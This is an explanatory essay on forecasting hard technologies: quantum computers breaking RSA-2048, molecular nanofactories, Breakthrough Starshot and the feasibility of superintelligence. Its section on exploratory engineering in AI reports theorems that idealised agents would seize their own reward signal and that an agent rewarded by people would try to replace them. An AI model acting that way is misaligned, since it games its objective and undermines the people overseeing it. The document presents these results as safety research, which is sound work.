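In 2010, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor an RSA-2048 number was about a billion, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Gidney and Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), and Gidney reduced it to less than one million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025). Lower estimates followed in 2026 from *The Pinnacle Architecture*, from the company Oratomic in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, and from Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob.

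| Date | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links to nearest neighbours, one error per 1,000 operations |
| May 2025 | Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| February 2026 | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | About 100,000 | Nearly a month | Each qubit linked to ten others, some of them distant |
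| March 2026 | Oratomic | 26,000 | 10 to 100 times "a few days" | Atoms that lasers can move around |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that almost never flip between 0 and 1 |

The estimate fell from 20 million physical qubits to one million entirely because of better theory, since Gidney assumed the same hardware both times. The 2019 method needed about 6,200 logical qubits, and a new method of approximate arithmetic cut this to about 1,400. Most of these are idle at any moment, so Gidney stores 1,280 in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400 in total. Another 131 active logical qubits need 1,352 each, or 177,112, and a working area takes 170,352 more. The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million to leave some slack.

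Each of these estimates is an upper limit, because a smaller machine might also be enough. The number of qubits needed depends on how efficient the program and the error correction are, so it can fall while the hardware stays the same. Fusion is different because physics fixes the triple product that a plasma must reach. From 2010 to 2025 the number of qubits needed halved about every year and a half. If that continued, it would drop below Gidney's 1,400 *logical* qubits by about 2039, which would require another improvement in the algorithm itself.

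Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions, which the 2026 estimates did. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has demonstrated the Pinnacle design's long-range links in superconducting devices. They think a flat grid of half a million qubits is probably easier to build than a more complicated machine with a fifth as many.

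The Alice & Bob estimate depends on "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two kinds of error. Its headline figure assumes a qubit can go about 100 years without flipping. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the company has reported an average of 44 minutes. That is about a million times too short. With a flip time of around an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues' estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits, which is still a small number and may be the more useful one.

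"Breaking encryption" also covers several targets. Many websites and cryptocurrencies use elliptic-curve keys, which are much shorter than RSA keys. Babbush and colleagues calculate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about 9 minutes, if the machine had done the first half of the work in advance. Forecasts for breaking elliptic-curve keys should therefore probably be earlier than forecasts for breaking RSA-2048.

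### The sceptics

Some scientists doubt that anyone will ever build a large quantum computer. Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that a useful machine would have at least 1,000 qubits and therefore about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes. He thinks nobody could control so many continuously varying quantities. Scott Aaronson and others reply that nobody has to control them all. A thousand tossed coins can land in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, each with its own probability, and tossing them isn't difficult. The operator controls qubits singly and in pairs, and the checks in an error-correcting code turn small continuous errors into distinct ones that the code can repair.

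That reply refutes the argument from large numbers. Dyakonov also doubts that real devices can meet the threshold theorem's assumptions closely enough, and only experiments can settle whether they can.

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a more testable case that good quantum error correction will remain out of reach. He argues that errors in quantum devices will be correlated, and that the effort needed to keep noise low enough grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Defenders of quantum computing answer that known physics contains no such obstacle, so if Kalai is right, he has made a major discovery.

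Willow is evidence against his view, because its errors fell by more than half at each step up to d = 7. But the unexplained bursts are correlated errors, the kind he warned about. Google Quantum AI also estimated that correlated errors of other kinds made up 17 per cent of the error budget on a similar 72-qubit chip, and expected that share to grow as engineers removed the simpler errors. An experiment with about 100 qubits can't rule out an obstacle that appears at 100,000, but it does make the sceptics' position harder to defend than it was before 2024.

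### Roadmaps and expert estimates

At the end of 2026, quantum computers are still far too small to break encryption. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026) lists 98 qubits for Quantinuum's Helios and 120 for IBM's Nighthawk r2. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology have held 6,100 atoms in an array, but the array is not a working computer. In December, Quantinuum claimed the first universal, fault-tolerant logical computation with real-time decoding on graphics processors. In a separate test, reported in the International Business Times article *Quantinuum Stock Surges* (2026), the decoding cut errors from 10.8 to 0.7 per cent per layer of operations. This is progress, but at that error rate an algorithm with billions of operations would fail almost at once.

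Quantinuum plans to finish Apollo, its first fully fault-tolerant computer, in 2029. *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* (Jacobs, May 2025) reported the same date, and *Quantinuum Outlines Nexus Roadmap for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (NewsBreak, 2026) reported that the company repeated it in November 2026. The date has not changed in eighteen months, but that period is too short to prove much. IBM also hopes to have a fault-tolerant machine by 2029 and aims for 100,000 qubits by 2033.

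A fault-tolerant quantum computer can still be too small to break encryption. Under IBM's 2025 roadmap, its 2029 machine would have 200 logical qubits, about a seventh of what Gidney's method needs. IBM did meet its 2020 roadmap's target of a chip with more than 1,000 qubits in 2023, but that target did not depend on the qubits' error rates, which are harder to improve on schedule.

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has regularly asked a few dozen experts how likely it is that, by various dates, a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The experts choose from ranges such as "less than 5 per cent" or "more than 70 per cent". In the 2024 survey, the average chance within ten years was about 19 per cent if each answer is read at the bottom of its range, and about 34 per cent if read at the top. The experts answered before Gidney's 2025 paper and the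 lower estimates that followed.

Most of the surveyed experts work on quantum technology, so they know the obstacles well but may also be hopeful about their own field. There is little evidence yet of how well calibrated they are. In 2015 Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo who later co-wrote the survey reports, put the chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. No machine had done so by December 2026. He had considered that outcome more likely, but it is equally consistent with a much lower estimate, such as one in a hundred.

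### The six questions for quantum computers

| Question | Breaking RSA-2048, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does theory permit it? | Yes, if errors are rare enough and not strongly correlated |
| Is there an existence proof? | No; there are only small logical qubits and short logical computations |
| Is there a measurable threshold? | Yes; anyone can multiply the two primes and check the answer |
| Does anybody know a route? | Yes, in detail on paper, but not how to build the hardware at that size |
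| Is there a trend or reference class? | The estimated requirement has fallen fast; Λ has too short a record to extend |
| How have earlier dates fared? | IBM met a target for qubit numbers; most dates for fault-tolerant machines have not yet come due |

### Replacing encryption without knowing the date

Governments cannot wait for a reliable forecast, because spies can copy encrypted messages today and store them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Post-quantum encryption addresses this threat by running on ordinary computers but using mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm can't solve.

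Mosca proposed a simple test for when to start. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. There is a problem if:

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital needs 8 years to change its systems, and its records must stay private for 20. A record it sends just before the change will still be sensitive 28 years from now, so the hospital is safe only if no machine that can break the encryption appears in that time. It therefore needs to know whether the chance of such a machine within 28 years is small enough to ignore, rather than the most likely arrival date. Experts put the chance at 19 to 34 per cent for the first ten years alone, which is too high to ignore.

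Replacing encryption is slow, so the work began early. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new algorithms in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024 (Caballar, 2026, *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*). It then proposed discouraging the old methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports those dates because, he says, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

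A 2026 executive order moved the deadline for American federal agencies to finish the transition from 2035 to 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. New equipment for national security systems must comply from 1 January 2027. The network company Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption already protects 73 per cent of the human traffic that reaches it, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

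Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins behind an old type of lock that exposes the public key. Where the owners have died or lost their keys, nobody can move the coins to a safer address, and they will stay there until someone can take them with a quantum computer.

Post-quantum encryption may also prove breakable, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems it relies on are hard. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. Two days later the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the AI companies' recent discoveries. Specialists who reviewed Anthropic's work said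 that a practical attack was still very far off, and that anyone who stopped migrating would be left with RSA, which takes far fewer quantum resources to break. One of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, recommends combining several encryption systems so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

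## Molecular manufacturing and interstellar probes

Molecular manufacturing would build objects by placing reactive molecules in exact positions, and an interstellar probe would fly past a planet of another star. Neither would violate any known law of physics, but nobody has demonstrated a way to achieve either. Their supporters have mostly calculations, whereas fusion and quantum computing researchers have working machines that they can improve.

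### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler uses the term "exploratory engineering" for using established physics to argue that a device is possible before anyone knows how to make it. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, ordinary engineers design a product in order to manufacture it, while exploratory engineers design one to learn what a future factory could produce. The method gives no dates because it studies what Drexler calls "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* on his blog Overcoming Bias.

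Drexler's usual example of the method is Tsiolkovsky, who worked out what rockets could do half a century before anyone could build one big enough to reach orbit. A designer using it chooses parts whose behaviour known physics can predict, even if better parts might exist, and leaves wide safety margins so that the design still works if some of the numbers are wrong. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the result as a lower bound, meaning that future engineers should be able to do at least this well. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, whose title is another name for the method, Nick Szabo excludes wormholes, because the physics is too new, and breakthroughs in weather forecasting, because they would need new science.

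One objection is that a single hidden error could ruin such a design. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reply with an example of Drexler's. Suppose a machine needs five parts, and engineers can think of ten ways to make each part. Each way has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the chance that every part has at least one working version is:

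(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ = 0.995

The machine would have a 3 per cent chance of working with only one version of each part, and a 99.5 per cent chance with ten independent versions. But the ten versions may not be independent. If each part also has a 10 per cent chance of a problem that would make all ten versions fail, the machine's chance of working falls to about 59 per cent.

### What Drexler calculated

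Drexler applied the method to manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis. He later summarised it in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). The book describes a desktop "nanofactory" in which conveyors bring reactive molecules to tiny positioning devices, which press them together so that they bond at chosen places. Larger devices then join the pieces into objects big enough to see.

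Drexler calculated that with suitable molecules each device could perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. The devices are fast because they are small. An arm a million times shorter, with its tip moving at the same speed, completes each stroke in a millionth of the time. Even so, one arm adding a million carbon atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond. A useful factory therefore needs enormous numbers of arms, which Drexler's nanofactories could provide by building more nanofactories.

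Heat makes every molecule vibrate, so he also had to show that an arm could hold its tip steady. For a tip held in place as if by a spring, the typical wobble is:

√(kT/s)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the stiffness of the spring. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a wobble of 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, more than seven times the wobble. The chance of finding the tip that far out of place along a given line is about 2 in 10 trillion. If the real stiffness is a quarter of the assumed value, the wobble only doubles, but the chance rises to about 2 in 10,000. So a modest mistake in one input can change the predicted error rate a billionfold, unless the designer leaves a very wide margin.

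### Smalley's objections

Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such machines were impossible. He argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

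Smalley then argued that enzymes work only in water, and so cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials used in modern technology. That claim was too strong, because some biological catalysts work outside ordinary water. Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes, and that if two molecules reacted wrongly, the designer could choose different molecules or a different product. In his last letter, Smalley said he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

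Drexler made the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley's last objection is harder to dismiss, because a shortage of reliable reactions would make many designs fail at once, and the 99.5 per cent calculation leaves out shared problems of this kind. Drexler needs only enough working reactions to build a nanofactory's own parts. Chemists could test whether enough of them work, but the letters contained no such experiments. Smalley also claimed that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had in effect admitted that the idea could not work. This does not follow, since an argument that something is possible can be sound without a plan for building it.

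The physicist Richard Jones, who favours a nanotechnology closer to biology, took a more moderate view in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors that invalidate Drexler's book *Nanosystems* and no obvious breach of physical law, but he saw serious difficulties.

### The 2006 verdict and what people have built since

In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, assessed Drexler's proposal in *A Matter of Size*. It agreed that his arguments used accepted science, and that people could calculate the performance of such factories in theory. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the factories would carry out, how fast and efficiently they would run, how many errors they would make, or which line of research would be best. Computer models could show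 that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to make it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the long-term vision.

The committee compared Drexler's work with Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and with studies of space elevators, cables that would reach from the ground into orbit. Rockets and space elevators both began as respectable calculations. Rockets have since carried people to the Moon, but nobody has built a space elevator.

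Researchers had already moved single atoms by 2006. In 1990 a team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which stayed in place only near absolute zero. In 2008 a team in Japan swapped individual tin and silicon atoms on a surface at room temperature. In 2012 an Australian-led team made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom placed in silicon, and in 2013 chemists in Manchester built a molecular machine that very slowly joined a few amino acids in a set order. Biochemists can now design new proteins and fold DNA into chosen shapes. Despite this progress, nobody has built a nanofactory, or a machine that makes large, stiff objects with every atom in its intended place. Open Philanthropy reviewed the technology's risks and found little consensus on whether it is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive.

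Supporters have given dates anyway. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, was more careful and said that timetables "can only be guessed at". It also quoted an IBM researcher who expected transistors to reach atomic scale in about 2020 if the trend continued. The 2006 committee extended a similar trend and got about 2046. Both dates are forecasts for atom-sized transistors, not for nanofactories.

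### Breakthrough Starshot

In April 2016 the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. He pledged $100 million for a proof of concept. According to Surf Wiki, he estimated that the full mission would cost $5 to 10 billion and that the first probe could leave around 2036.

Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* (2025) describes the design. A rocket would carry a probe weighing about as much as a paperclip into space, where the probe would open a reflective sail four metres wide. Lasers on the ground would then push the sail with 100 gigawatts of light for about ten minutes, until it reached a fifth of the speed of light, or 60,000 kilometres per second. The fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, has reached about 190 kilometres per second by falling towards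 the Sun.

A probe that carried its own fuel could not reach Starshot's target speed of 60,000 kilometres per second. With the hydrogen engine used for the Moon landing, whose exhaust speed was 4.1 kilometres per second, the rocket equation gives a ratio of fuelled mass to empty mass of e^(60,000/4.1). That number has more than 6,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Starshot avoids the problem by using lasers on the ground to push the probe.

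Explaining Science's *Breakthrough Starshot* (2026) puts Proxima Centauri, the closest star in the system, 4.3 light years away. The journey at full speed would take:

4.3 ÷ 0.2 = 21.5, or about 22 years

The probe's signal would need another 4.3 years to reach Earth. The kinetic energy of each gram would be:

½ × 0.001 kg × (6 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 1.8 × 10¹² joules

The craft's kinetic energy would be about 500,000 kilowatt-hours, or the energy of 430 tonnes of TNT. Relativity adds about 3 per cent. The lasers would emit 6 × 10¹³ joules in ten minutes, about 33 times as much, because light exerts little force for the energy it carries. Even a perfect reflector in a 100-gigawatt beam feels a force of only about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. That is enough to accelerate a craft of a gram or two at tens of thousands of g.

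The physics is straightforward, but engineers have not solved several parts of the design:

- Many small lasers must act as one, with their light waves in step. Researchers have done this with tens of lasers in a laboratory.
- The lasers must correct for turbulence in the atmosphere millions of times a second. Starshot's leaders called this potentially the largest technical hurdle.
- The sail must weigh about a gram, survive the beam and stay centred in it. If it absorbed a thousandth of the light, 100 megawatts would heat it and destroy it almost at once. Engineers have assembled pieces of the best material, silicon nitride, only on a scale of millimetres.
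- A transmitter weighing a gram or so must send a signal that people can detect from more than four light years away.
- Other countries must accept a laser that could also serve as a weapon.

The lasers are also far too expensive. Kelvin Long, an engineer who worked on the project, told Scientific American that their price must fall from $100 per watt to between 1 and 5 cents. That would cut the cost of 100 gigawatts from $10 trillion to between $1 billion and $5 billion. The price would have to fall by 32 to 37 per cent a year to reach Long's target in the 20 years that Milner hoped for, which is nearly as fast as the price of transistors fell. Long thinks a launch might be possible in 30 or 40 years, but that would still require the price to fall by 17 to 26 per cent a year, compared with about 10 per cent a year for solar panels.

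Starshot is now on hold. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose ideas it drew on, estimates that it spent about $4.5 million of the promised $100 million. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, argues that the project has not failed. He says its leaders paused it in 2024 after a first phase that met its aim of looking for fatal flaws and possible solutions. Scientific American also reports that the researchers found no technical flaw in the basic plan. Benford has a good case if Starshot was a feasibility study, and Centauri Dreams' *Reflections on Breakthrough Starshot* (2023) described it in similar terms before the pause. But the 2036 launch date depended on money and cheap lasers that have not arrived.

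### From a possible device to a date

A good exploratory design can refute a claim that something is impossible and show researchers which parts to test first. It is little help in predicting when anyone will build the device, because the delay depends on tools, money and demand. Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation 54 years before the first satellite. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, and engineers built working ones within about a decade. Charles Babbage had designed a mechanical computer a century earlier, but nobody in his lifetime could machine its parts accurately enough.

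As with the famous programmes of the twentieth century, people mostly remember the designs that later worked.

| Question | Molecular manufacturing | Starshot probe |
|---|---|---|
| Does theory permit it? | Probably, but the range of workable reactions is uncertain | Yes for the propulsion; the whole system is uncertain |
| Is there an existence proof? | In part: ribosomes build proteins | In part: sunlight has pushed much slower sails |
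| Is there a measurable threshold? | Yes, if forecasters specify the product, speed and error rate | Yes, a signal arrives from a probe near the star |
| Does anybody know a route? | No, only possible first steps | In outline, with major parts untested |
| Is there a trend or reference class? | Chip features have shrunk, but that is a different technology | Laser prices, which must fall very fast for decades |
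| How have earlier dates fared? | Forecasts for the 2020s look much too early | The 2036 launch now looks very unlikely |

### Exploratory engineering in AI

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) applied the method to intelligent machines. They wanted to find safety problems in future AI systems before anyone built them, and acknowledged that they were stretching Drexler's definition.

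Muehlhauser and Hibbard's main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect decision-maker by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every universe that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight, so that a program one bit longer counts half as much. It rules out universes that conflict with its observations, or reduces their weight, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The full version requires infinite computation, so no computer can run it, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard restricted the method to finite versions.

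Researchers can prove theorems about such agents. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that some of them would seize control of their own reward signal instead of doing the intended task. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this to rats that press a lever to stimulate their brains and stop eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by people would try to replace them with a more reliable source of reward. Hibbard found conditions that prevent agents from seizing their reward signal, including a goal defined by the agent's own model of the world rather than by an incoming signal.

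These results apply part of Drexler's method to AI. They hold for any machine that fits the assumptions, no matter who builds it or when. Researchers can use them to choose safety problems to work on now, even if approximating AIXI is not a fruitful path to human-level AI, as some experts think.

Theoretical models such as AIXI don't show that anybody can build a superintelligence. Drexler could use known physics to calculate how much the tip of a molecular manipulator would wobble because he had specified its stiffness and temperature. AIXI is also fully specified, but even a finite version can require an impractical amount of computing. With ten possible actions at each step, an agent looking 50 steps ahead has 10⁵⁰ sequences to compare. A computer that checked a billion billion sequences every second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to compare them all for just one candidate universe. Developers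 can build practical AI systems, but they have no theory that predicts from the design alone what a much larger system will be able to do.

Without such a theory, a designer cannot leave a safety margin either. Tsiolkovsky could assume heavier fuel tanks than he expected and check whether the rocket would still reach orbit. Nobody knows how to make the equivalent check for a machine meant to outperform every human expert, because nobody knows how much memory, computing or training would be enough. Brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain in software, comes closer to Drexler's method because the brain supplies the design. Exploratory engineering can support conditional claims about how certain kinds of machine would behave, but it cannot provide the detailed feasibility argument that Drexler attempted for nanofactories when the superintelligence has no specified design.

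## Superintelligence: whether it can be built

Nobody has a design for a superintelligence, so the argument that people can build one starts from something that already exists, the human brain.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, shows that a physical object can do mathematics, write novels and design aircraft. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

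To argue from the brain to superintelligence, one must also assume that engineers can reproduce in a machine what the brain does in living tissue, and that such machines can far surpass the best humans. The brain is not evidence for the second assumption, because no brain is far more capable than those of the best humans.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum possible intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit so recently. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers do not share. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and for most of history the brain had to run on whatever food people could find.

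People with much the same kind of brain also differ widely in ability. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a forecasting contest in which a perfect score was 0, random guessing scored 0.5, and the worst possible score was 2. In the first year, ordinary participants scored 0.37 and the best group scored 0.25. The best group forecast events 300 days ahead more accurately than other people forecast events 100 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore not near the limit of possible accuracy, though the results don't show how much the best forecasters could be improved on.

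Some tasks have a ceiling close to human ability. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and small errors in weather measurements grow until they spoil any long-range forecast, however powerful the computer. A sensible definition of superintelligence must exclude such tasks. The same paper accepts that prediction has limits but finds no reason to think humans are near them in general.

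### Computing power

Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster. The skull limits the size of a brain, whereas a data centre can fill a warehouse. Engineers can also copy a trained program, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Nobody can copy a doctor's knowledge into a colleague, so each new doctor needs about 25 years of upbringing and education.

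To compare the two directly, one needs an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he trusts most counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and each carries a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average:

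10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

The average rate is low because signals use energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 signals per second from each neuron would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell, and a computer can represent that with a single addition. His range therefore starts at 10¹³ operations a second. It ends at 10¹⁷, which allows about 100 operations per signal at the highest signal rate, in case synapses or learning are more complicated.

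Another method starts from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that imitating the retina takes about a billion calculations a second and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the rest of the brain may work quite differently from the retina.

Physics also gives a rough upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, but he thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough.

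Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith's range is therefore equivalent to the computing speed of between 0.01 and 100 such chips, and large AI companies own hundreds of thousands. The chip uses 700 watts, 35 times as much as the brain. Each operation on the chip takes about 200 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, so even if an operation has to erase several thousand bits, chips could become tens of thousands of times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit.

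These figures don't cover how to write the software. Carlsmith stresses that it may be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computing than running it. A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough data transfer to use all those operations.

If the software existed, machines could outdo people by working faster and in greater numbers, even if no single copy reasoned better than a person. A researcher who worked 100 times as fast would finish a year's work in under four days. But greater speed and numbers would not be enough for every task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move.

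### Chalmers's argument from extendible methods

Leaving out his remarks on timing, Chalmers's main argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If they do, somebody will build AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If such AI exists, somebody or something will build AI far above human level.

By "far above" he means at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Each premise assumes that no disaster or decision to stop interferes.

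His case for the second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain in software isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

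By definition, extending an extendible method produces a smarter system. The argument therefore depends on whether the method that first reaches human level can still be extended at that point. Since Chalmers wrote, companies have extended machine learning many times. But it could stall near human level if systems learn mainly by imitating people. For example, a program that perfectly predicts the moves of average chess players will play like an average chess player.

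AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, avoided this problem by learning from about five million games against itself and no human games. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It could learn this way because the rules of Go determine who has won. Computers can also check a formal proof or run tests on code, but they can't check in the same way whether a peace treaty will last.

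Human experts, like machine learning systems, depend on feedback, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists chess masters among those who perform well and parole officers among those who perform badly. Machine learning may therefore go far beyond human level in some fields but not in others. Human performance is also easier to exceed where experts are poor, and in several such fields simple statistical formulas already predict better than the experts do.

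The third premise requires each generation of AI to be better at designing the next by a similar proportion. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as capable as the first designers. If the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thinks a more likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to continue. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are evidence about which pattern is more accurate.

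### What theory can predict

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence in 2007. An agent faces every environment that a computer program could describe and gets a score between 0 and 1 in each. Its intelligence is the weighted sum:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × score

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits, and an agent scored 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Its intelligence would be 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or 0.1125.

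AIXI, the perfect decision-maker that Muehlhauser and Hibbard used in their exploratory engineering, has by construction the highest possible score on this measure. But no program can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out the score of AIXI, a person or a chatbot. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language even AIXI can behave foolishly. The theory defines "more intelligent" precisely but does not establish how far above humans a buildable machine could get.

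Scaling laws concern machines that people do build. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted this formula to several hundred models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. For a model with 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. This raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text from about 14 to 16 per cent.

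Engineers can use the formula to predict a model's loss before they spend money on training it, but not to tell whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can prove a theorem that a model with a loss of 1.94 cannot. The formula is a curve fitted to data, and no deeper theory guarantees that it holds for much larger models. It also leaves out the training by trial and error that many newer models receive afterwards. No formula gives the loss at which a model would count as superintelligent.

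### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation, or copying a particular brain in software, is the one route to human-level AI whose steps people can list in advance. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed them in a 2008 roadmap. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with microscopes. Software would turn the images into a list of cells and connections, with an estimate of how each one behaves. A computer would then run this model, connected to a real or simulated body.

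Researchers have made progress on the early steps. In 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and other researchers used it in a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons help control feeding. In 2025 another team mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with about 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which updates the roadmap, treats recording brain activity as a task alongside mapping and simulation, because a wiring map doesn't fully show how the cells behave.

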